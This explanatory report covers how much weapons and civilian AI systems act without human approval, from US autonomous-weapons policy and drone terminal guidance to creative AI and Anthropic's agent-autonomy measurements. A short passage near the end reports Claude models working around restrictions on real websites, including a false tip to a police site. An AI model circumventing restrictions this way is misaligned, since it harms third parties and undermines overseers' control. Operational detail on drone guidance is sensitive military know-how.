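Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings.

Horowitz writes that the directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people think it does, and that the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". On this account, it requires an informed human decision before the use of force, by someone who is accountable for it. That decision can come well before the weapon finds anything to attack.

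Horowitz gives the example of an air-to-air missile with AI targeting, fired where radio links do not work. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. Like ChinaTalk's loitering munition, the missile then finds its own target with image-recognition software, and nobody can overrule it after launch. No human is in the loop when the missile picks its target, but in Horowitz's view the commander and operator have already exercised judgment, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles.

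Horowitz's harder example is an uncrewed jet ordered to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The commander chooses the mission and the type of target, and the jet launches missiles at the bombers it identifies. The commander's decision covers more time and more possible targets, so it contains less information about each attack. Horowitz still counts it as human judgment because the commander remains responsible and the jet's software has passed its tests. An autonomous tank would be a harder case still because it would encounter much more varied targets and surroundings, and he expects people to supervise one closely.

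This standard is coherent, but it leaves open how much a commander must know. A commander who has seen that only bombers are over a stretch of ocean is well informed about what a jet sent there will attack, while one who sends the same jet into a busy air corridor is mostly relying on the software. The directive addresses this indirectly by requiring testing, training and limits on time and area. Scharre reads those limits as ruling out any weapon that could roam indefinitely or anywhere. That is a real restriction, though the permitted time and area could still be large.

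Pentagon officials don't always describe the policy this way. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong if being in the loop means approving each attack, because the directive has a category for weapons that attack without further human intervention, and the Phalanx has had an automatic mode for decades.

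Horowitz distinguishes a tactical loop, which covers each attack, from an operational loop, which covers the decision to send forces and authorise them to kill. The official may have meant the operational loop, which always includes a person. The statement would then be true, but it would also be true of a swarm that picked all its own targets after a commander launched it. Horowitz thinks senior leaders add to the confusion by citing a requirement that does not exist, and would prefer them to talk about human responsibility.

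The US has a stricter rule for nuclear weapons than for other weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as Horowitz quotes it, commits the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. This suggests that the looser rule for other weapons is deliberate.

### The tanks that scatter

Just Security uses the example of a tank formation to test the definition of a specific target group. Aerial reconnaissance finds the formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. The question is whether the drones may search for them.

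Suppose the operator saw eight tanks of the same model together on a road before approving the attack, and the drones then need twenty minutes to get there. At launch the swarm is semi-autonomous because a person has selected a particular formation, which is almost word for word the directive's own example. If the tanks are still on the road when the drones arrive, the swarm is still semi-autonomous, even though the drones can divide the tanks among themselves and choose when to dive.

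Once the tanks scatter, the drones need a way to recognise them. A tank driving cross-country at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes. If the formation broke up just after launch, its tanks could by then be anywhere within a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which could also contain tanks the operator never saw.

If a surveillance aircraft has followed each of the eight tanks and sends their positions to the swarm, the drones are still attacking the tanks the operator selected, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. But if the drones only have image-recognition software trained on that model of tank, they are searching an area for a type of target, which the directive expressly excludes from the meaning of "specific target group". The drones would also attack a ninth tank of the same model from another unit, because the software could not distinguish it from the others.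 The software would then be selecting the targets, even if the operator intended to attack only the eight.

Limiting the search to a box on the map would help protect people outside the box, but it would not help the drones identify which tanks inside it had belonged to the formation.

The brigade's lawyers would have two reasonable replies. The first is that the definition depends on intention. The brigade intends the drones to attack only those eight tanks, so an attack on a ninth would be an error by a semi-autonomous weapon, and all weapons sometimes hit the wrong target. This doesn't seem very convincing if the drones have no means of carrying out the intention, because any autonomous weapon could then be classed as semi-autonomous if its owner merely hoped it would hit the right targets.

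The better reply draws on the rule for homing missiles. If reconnaissance shows no other tanks within 50 kilometres, any tank the drones find is very likely one of the eight, so matching the model is enough to pick out the group. The label then depends on how recent the reconnaissance is. It may well still hold after less than an hour, but probably not after three hours with reinforcements on the road, even though the drones and their orders would be the same.

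The 2023 text also requires a weapon to break off its attack or ask for more instructions if it cannot complete the attack within the limits its commander intended. A swarm whose formation has disappeared should arguably do the same, unless its commander had meant it to chase the tanks.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a more direct rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. If such a weapon lost its radio link, it had to be designed not to select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. Drones that could not tell the eight tanks from others would have had to hold fire. The 2023 text omits this rule. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary, since a weapon that starts picking its own targets when the link fails is autonomous by definition. But a plain design rule is easier to test than a definition, and the question is most likely to come up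 when the link is jammed.

A semi-autonomous swarm needs no senior review, but an autonomous one needs approval from three officials before development and again before fielding. A commander who uses an autonomous swarm to hunt scattered tanks without that approval is breaking the directive. Just Security adds that if the drones' actions then violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. It calls on the Pentagon to explain how narrowly an operator must define a group.

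### Other countries and the Red Cross

There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 position defines autonomous weapons broadly, as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which later starts an attack itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target, called a target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. This definition fits the scattered tanks better than the American one does, because a swarm that attacks anything matching a model of a tank is using a target profile, however the operator first described the formation. The Red Cross also regards mines as rudimentary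 autonomous weapons, whereas Directive 3000.09 excludes them.

The UK has no official definition of autonomous weapons and declined to adopt one when a House of Lords committee urged it to. Older British doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which excluded practically every existing weapon. The main rulebook is now JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It covers all military AI, from supply software to weapons, and deals with how officials assess a system's risks and who is responsible for them. Under British policy since 2022, weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. That involvement may mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand.

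The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, identifies three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, including the American and British ones. Those two allow much the same range of weapons in practice, because both depend on context and neither requires a person to approve each attack. The British policy does at least declare something unacceptable, whereas Horowitz emphasises that the American directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

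The US has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which the Red Cross and many states favour. According to Horowitz, this is because the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. A soldier cannot control an artillery shell after firing it, for example. Supporters of the phrase could answer that the shell lands roughly where the soldier aimed it and does not select a target from the objects there.

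China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: they are powerful enough to kill, work without human intervention or control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings until their abilities exceed what people expected. A 2022 Chinese paper separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have similar characteristics, from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control.

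Whether Israel's Harpy drone counts as autonomous depends on the definition used. Since the early 1990s the drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition.

| Definition | Does the Harpy count as autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US | Yes, arguably | It picks out radars itself, and "enemy radars" is a type of target |
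| Red Cross | Yes | A radar signal that matches its target profile triggers the attack |
| UK, older doctrine | No | It does not understand its commander's intent |
| UK, current policy | No official answer | Officials would judge whether the human involvement suited the context |
| China, 2018 | No | It attacks only radars, and does not learn new abilities |

A government that could choose the definition could therefore field the Harpy and truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons. Another weakness of China's list is that a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would require its supporters to give up almost nothing. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would already be illegal under the laws of war, and few commanders would want one that nobody could stop.

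A broad definition of autonomous weapons does not necessarily bring strict limits, though. The US can use a broad definition partly because weapons labelled "autonomous" only have to go through a review, and the most common defensive weapons are exempt even from that. The Red Cross also defines the category broadly, but calls for a ban on only some of the weapons in it.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about speeding up AI adoption across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It also ordered a review of the directive every year, whereas the 2012 version had required officials to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years.

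The memorandum did not specify new definitions or exemptions. It called for the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to match its wider policy. That policy calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which is in tension with its call for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, but the words "as needed" probably allow it.

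Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the dangers. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that an accident abroad could lead a host country to withdraw US access to bases or airspace, giving adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Horowitz, who was less worried, told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to cope with new technology and that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate panel has since approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

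The Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. Either way, no public text shows whether the definitions, reviews or exemptions have changed, so the question of the scattered tanks remains as it was under the 2023 version.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved quickly to expand its use of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November that set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also stated that the defence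 secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

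## How far do creative systems and other civilian agents act alone?

The public record of how much owners let their systems do alone is better for civilian systems than for weapons. Streaming services count the AI-generated songs uploaded to them, and courts have ruled on who can be the author of a picture. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured how often its users let an agent work without approval.

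### Five stages of creative work

Most creative work goes through five stages: setting a brief, having an idea, executing it, selecting a version and publishing it. For a concert poster, the brief might be to sell tickets to a jazz night, and the idea might be to draw a saxophone as a city skyline. A designer draws several versions, the promoter picks one and the venue puts it up.

The label "AI-generated" normally describes only how a work was executed. If software produced every sound in a song, the song gets this label whether its maker wrote the lyrics and threw away forty versions or nobody, including the person who uploaded it, has ever played it.

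Botto, an art project the German artist Mario Klingemann launched in 2021, is an unusually thorough attempt to hand over the middle stages to software. The software writes its own prompts and generates thousands of images a week, and a model of its voters' tastes narrows them to 350. People who hold Botto's digital tokens vote for one of these, which goes to auction, and their votes influence what the software makes next. Because people designed Botto, vote on its themes and choose the picture it sells, it seems closer to a very productive studio assistant than to the autonomous artist the project calls itself.

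Ordinary design software has also begun to run several steps from one instruction. In October 2025 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, previewed Project Moonlight, an assistant that works across several Adobe programs when a user describes what they want. The user gets a draft, which they can edit or throw away. The software does more of the work itself, but it is still assistive because nothing reaches the public until the user decides to use it.

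Advertising is the field where software has come closest to taking over publication. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a plan by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to the report, as quoted by Social Media Today, a brand would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and AI would make the whole advertisement, choose which users see it and suggest how much to spend. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, a web address could replace the picture, and Meta wanted all this working by the end of 2026.

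By the autumn of 2026, Meta had put into use at least part of its plan to create ads from a web address. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes new terms that make advertisers solely responsible for changes Meta's AI makes to their ads and let Meta crawl their websites. The terms don't show that Meta has completed the plan, because editing an existing ad is a smaller step than creating one from a web address. The crawling could, however, supply much of the material for new ads.

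Under Meta's terms, advertisers are responsible for their ads even when Meta's software chose the picture or wording. If an edited ad runs unless the advertiser objects, they are responsible for changes they simply didn't object to.

| Stage | Botto | Adobe's assistant | Meta's planned ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Klingemann and the voters | The user | The advertiser |
| Idea | Software | Mostly the user | Software |
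| Execution | Software | Software, then the user's own edits | Software |
| Selection | Software cuts thousands of images to 350, and voters pick one | The user | Unclear from reports of the plan |
| Publication | An auction follows the vote | The user | Software, to an audience it has chosen |

### Songs for an audience of bots

The best figures on AI-generated work come from Deezer, a French music-streaming service that uses its own software to detect fully AI-generated songs. Daily uploads of these songs grew from 10,000 in January 2025 to over 50,000 that November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported about 90,000 a day by July 2026, with AI songs making up more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. Growth may have paused since then,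 because the figure was still nearly 90,000 in October, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

AI songs account for only 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer, and Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. If the true figure was 85%, genuine listening to AI songs made up only 0.15 to 0.45% of all plays. On these figures, most of the fraud involved other music, since AI songs received at most about a third of the fake plays on the service.

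The fraud works because streaming services pool their royalties and divide them according to plays. A person who uploads thousands of songs can use bots to play them and take money from the pool that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. The law firm Venable (2026) describes people also using impersonation, misleading artist pages and artificially short tracks to reinforce mass uploads. Software both makes the songs and plays them, which is about as close as creative work has come to running by itself. This is possible largely because the songs don't have to be good. A person still opens the accounts and collects the money.

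Deezer's figures have some limits. The company sells its detection software to the rest of the industry, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise the problem. It also keeps AI songs out of its recommendations and excludes fake plays from royalties, so AI songs' small share of plays partly reflects its own policy. In July it began deleting AI songs that fraudsters had tried to promote with fake plays, along with any that nobody had played for six months. The detector examines only the sound, so it can't distinguish a song that someone spent a week directing from one that a script produced in a minute.

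Listeners also struggle to tell whether music is AI-generated. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people couldn't distinguish two AI songs from a human one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track. These are different groups, and one track in a large library is not much exposure, but many listeners are probably wrong about what their playlists contain.

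The survey also suggests that people care which stages AI takes over. About 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, but 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to use it to create a full track with little human involvement.

### Who was behind the band?

The Velvet Sundown, a previously unknown rock band, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025. It had no record of concerts, and its publicity photographs looked artificial. A man claiming to be its spokesman told reporters that it had used the music generator Suno, then admitted that he had no connection with the band. The band's page eventually described it as a synthetic project "guided by human creative direction", with AI supporting the composing, singing and pictures.

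By its own account, the band was a group of people using software, though it had first looked like a human band and then like a machine that had found a million listeners by itself. It is unclear from this anonymous account which stages those people handled. They might have rewritten every chorus, or only typed a genre and uploaded the result.

Tilly Norwood, an "actress" made with AI, caused a similar argument that September. Eline Van der Velden, whose production company created the character, had said that talent agencies were interested in representing it. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, objected that Norwood was not an actor but a character generated by a computer program. Van der Velden then described Norwood as a creative work and compared the technique to animation and puppetry. That description seems more accurate, because an agency that signed Norwood would be doing business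 with a company, whose staff decide what the character appears in.

Makers of creative systems get more publicity by claiming that a system acts independently, because an AI actress is more newsworthy than another animated character. Once actors and musicians object, the makers have more reason to stress the people involved. Musicians who use AI also have a reason to say they directed the work, because American copyright depends on it. Weapon makers face similar pressures, and outsiders should probably discount claims of either independence or human involvement until they can see who made which decision.

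### Tool or substitute for an author

In a January 2025 report on whether AI-generated material can have copyright, the US Copyright Office distinguished using AI as a tool to assist a human author from using it as a stand-in for human creativity. A film-maker who uses AI to remove a passer-by from a scene keeps the copyright in the film. A person who types a description and accepts the resulting picture has no copyright in it, because the software determined how to express the idea.

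The office illustrated this with a prompt for a photograph of a cat in a dressing gown, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The long prompt gave many instructions about lighting and focus but left out the cat's breed, pose and expression. The software filled these in and also gave the cat a human hand, which nobody had requested. The office concluded that with current systems, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author, and that running the same prompt repeatedly until a good picture appears doesn't change this. It left open the possibility that future tools could give users enough control.

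If someone feeds in their own drawing and it remains visible in the result, they still have copyright in that part. They can also copyright substantial changes to the output or a creative arrangement of several outputs. The day after it published the report, the office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had selected about 35 areas and regenerated each with AI. The registration covers the selection and arrangement but not the generated material.

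In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with the US Copyright Office, listing his own system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The ruling did not settle how much a person must contribute to count as an author. Thaler had told the office that the machine made the picture alone, and the court held that he had given up the argument that he was the author.

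Jason Allen's case is more relevant to how people use these systems. He wrote at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the AI-generated parts, and he sued in 2024. The office holds that the law protects control over the expression rather than effort, though Allen can fairly say that he worked harder on his picture than many photographers do on theirs. In 2023, by contrast, a Beijing court recognised a man as the author of an AI picture because he had chosen its prompts and settings.

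The American copyright rule concerns authorship, which is a separate question from whether a system assists or acts. An image generator that shows its user four pictures and waits for a choice is clearly assistive, but the Copyright Office does not consider the user the author of a picture merely for choosing it. American weapons policy requires less of the user, because an operator who approves a target that software found counts as having selected it.

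### How long agents work without interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at work as it happens, whereas courts and streaming services see finished works. It uses records from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and from the public interface that other companies use to build their own agents. Claude classified the records so that staff did not have to read customers' conversations.

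The study measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to let the agent run. The figure then fell slightly while the number of users doubled.

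Time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. These figures also predate the current generation of models, which can handle much longer tasks, so the longest turns may well be longer now.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. In those sessions, the user has let an assistive system act without step-by-step approval and is at best on the loop, no longer in it.

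More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic reads this, together with the rise in automatic approval, as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But the study reports both figures by experience, so it doesn't show that the same people switch off approval and interrupt more. The trends may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who didn't like it are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

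Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than to correct it. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is limited evidence that it can recognise when a task needs a person, an ability *Agents of Chaos* found missing in its agents, because a question can be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

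The study examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to notice. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

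"Involved in some way" is a looser standard than approving each action. Staff who checked the classifications found that Claude sometimes classified a person as involved when no one was, so the true figures are probably lower.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the work before releasing it and undo most mistakes. The study therefore provides little evidence of how people would supervise a system whose typical action cannot be undone. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. In the same study, it argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The data partly support that argument, but the company sells agents and would benefit from such a policy.

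A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that the average user spent 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Nobody could attentively approve every small action for that long, so users must spend some of those hours doing something else.

### What thirty agents allow

Anthropic's data cover one company's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 agents from many developers as they stood at the end of 2025. The team chose them from 95 candidates, keeping widely used or commercially important products that could do general work with little setup, and recorded 45 fields of information about each. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

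The index uses the user-role scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and an agent's level depended heavily on the kind of product. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they do one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5. Business agents were at level 1 or 2 while an employee designed them, but often at levels 3 to 5 once in use, when a new email or a database change could trigger them with nobody present.

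Products that do similar jobs also differ in which actions need approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires it for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries on once the user has sent a request. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but a company can let them run in the background without it. Most of the 30 agents rely on the same three families of models, so these differences come largely from what developers and customers allow, and less from what the models can do.

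Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way, although they carry out tasks by themselves, and some business platforms only offered the option to stop every agent at once. The four may have an undocumented stop control, but a buyer could not tell from the public material.

The index cannot show how autonomous AI products are in general, because a product had to reach at least level 2 to be included. A second person reviewed every entry and found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields. This is encouraging but limited evidence that raters agree, because most fields record facts such as a release date, and reviewing someone's answer is an easier test than having two people rate a system separately.

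### What usage logs cannot show

A log can record that a user clicked "approve", but not whether they read what they were approving. When automatic approval is on, it also can't record whether the user was watching the screen. A low rate of interruption may therefore mean either that the agent worked well or that nobody was monitoring it.

A model's developer also sees only part of the system its customers have built. A customer's staff might check every result before it goes out, and the developer's records would still show an agent working alone. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its models ordered ever took place. It thinks that many of the most alarming actions in its sample, such as apparent thefts of data, were security tests. It also could not link separate requests from the same customer's agent, so it could not see whether a series of harmless actions added up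 to a harmful one.

Interruption rates don't count mistakes that nobody notices. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they could not complete a task, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One of these actions affected a police website, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

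## Which weapons already select and attack targets, and why were they given that role?

Armed forces do not publish usage records like Anthropic's, so outsiders cannot count how often weapons attack without a person's approval. They have to infer this from official descriptions, sales material, battlefield reports and denials.

These sources vary in reliability. A seller's statement mainly shows what the company wants buyers to believe. A test shows that a weapon worked under conditions the tester chose. An official report depends on what its investigators saw and whom they had to rely on. Examining wreckage can reveal a drone's computer and software, but rarely which mode it was in when it crashed. Confirmation by someone with no stake in the answer is the best evidence, but it is rare in war.

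Armed forces have let weapons select and attack targets mostly for practical reasons. Some attacks arrive too fast for a person to respond, jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, and a force can have more drones than people to fly them.

### When there is no time to ask

A missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above it only once the missile is within about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds. A supersonic missile at 700 metres a second takes 40 seconds. In that time the crew must notice the missile, identify it, decide whether to shoot, and shoot, possibly while several others are on their way.

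The Phalanx gun has far less time because it is the ship's last defence. It reaches roughly 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile covers in five seconds. In automatic mode, the gun goes through the whole sequence by itself:

1. A search radar detects objects near the ship.
2. The computer checks whether an object's speed and course make it a threat.
3. A second radar tracks the object, and the gun fires.
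4. The radar follows both the object and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together.
5. The gun stops when the computer judges that the threat is over, and turns to the next one.

The Phalanx selects targets by how they move and cannot query an aircraft's transponder to check whether it is friendly, so any object whose approach to the ship meets its criteria can become a target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, metal strips that confuse enemy radar. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. The accident is good evidence that the gun selects its own targets, since no operator would have chosen to fire at the chaff.

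In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away in the Red Sea. It is unclear from public accounts whether the crew had set the gun to fire automatically, but a missile at that distance could reach the ship in only five or six seconds.

Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships with long-range missiles, gives its crew more time and therefore more choice. In some modes, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic mode, the captain makes much of the decision before any target appears, because the crew enters rules in advance about things like speed, height and direction. The system then fires at whatever matches those rules unless someone intervenes.

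The Army's Patriot batteries work in a similar way on land. The computer classifies objects by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode it recommends a launch and an operator approves it, while in automatic mode the battery launches unless the operator stops it. The main argument for automatic mode is that a ballistic missile can fall at more than a kilometre a second, which leaves an operator little time to approve a launch. Patriot batteries also shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which suggests that a human supervisor can't always prevent a mistaken launch.

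Trophy, which protects Israeli tanks, has the least time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 150 metres away can arrive in about a second, so the crew can only switch the system on in advance and rely on it.

The evidence for these automatic modes is strong. Governments describe them openly, crews have trained on them for decades, and the US directive on autonomous weapons includes an exemption written for them. These modes show that armed forces accepted weapons that select and engage targets long before the current wave of AI, at least against fast objects heading for the people under attack.

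### When jamming cuts the link

Most of the drones on the Ukrainian front are cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while watching video from an onboard camera. Both the video and the steering commands need a radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports that this link often fails as the drone nears its target. Russian units put portable jammers on or near valuable equipment and block signals within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and a vehicle can easily move out of its path in that time.

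Besides being jammed, a drone's radio signal can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says the country's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

Terminal guidance is the usual answer. It is onboard software that steers a weapon through its last stretch to a target, even if the radio link is lost. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems of this kind, works as follows:

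1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN code to switch on the targeting function. An enemy who captures the drone can't use the function without it.
2. The pilot flies towards the front by video, while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal.
3. If the link becomes unreliable on the way, the pilot turns on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.
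4. The pilot searches for a target, checks it on an enlarged part of the picture and locks on.
5. The software takes over the flying and dives at the chosen point. It can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.
6. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone's path, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. Otherwise, the attack continues without the pilot.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how its target lock works. When a truck is in view, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network updates the truck's outline as it moves. The module costs about $50 to $100.

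In both systems, the pilot chooses the particular vehicle. The software has to track that vehicle in the image, but does not need to classify it as a tank or a tractor. With terminal guidance, a human therefore still makes the decision to attack, but there may be nobody who can stop the attack afterwards.

How much this matters depends on how far from the target the pilot can lock on. CSIS reports that target recognition has improved from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link at lock-on would fly alone for 11 seconds from 300 metres, 36 seconds from 1 kilometre and 72 seconds from 2 kilometres. The scene can change in a minute, for example if an ambulance pulls up beside the targeted tank. From further away, the pilot also sees the target smaller and less clearly, and many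 FPV drones still use low-resolution analogue video.

American weapons have similar functions. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the link to the operator, though Just Security notes that operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

Ukraine has kept some manual control even in long-range drone strikes. The Lyutyi drone, which is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that a person still mainly steers the final approach. One operator described a target over 1,250 kilometres away and a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. Ukrainian officials would not explain how they keep the link working over such a distance.

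### How much does terminal guidance improve the hit rate?

The most widely repeated figures come from the interviews in CSIS's study:

| Who steers the last stretch | Reported success rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot, on most missions with cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators |
| A highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | Front-line operators |
| A pilot, as a general estimate | 10–20% | Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies |
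| Software | 70–80% | Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies |

These estimates come from people who use or make the drones, not from a trial. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but its ranges imply a gain of anywhere from 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%), which suggests that the numbers are rough. For the best pilots, the gain would be about 1.4 to 2.7 times.

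It is also unclear what counts as a success. Ukrainian operators expect a guided drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", so a strike on any part of a tank may count even if the tank survives. Some interviewees may have counted only drones that got far enough to lock on, leaving out those that crashed or went off course earlier. Units may also save the better drones for easier or more valuable targets.

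Still, a large improvement is quite believable. The study reports that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the reported success rates, since a hit would take about eight drones on average at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. But the success rates and the numbers of attempts come from the same interviews, so they don't confirm each other independently.

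The software helps inexperienced pilots most, which may be its main attraction for an army short of people. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

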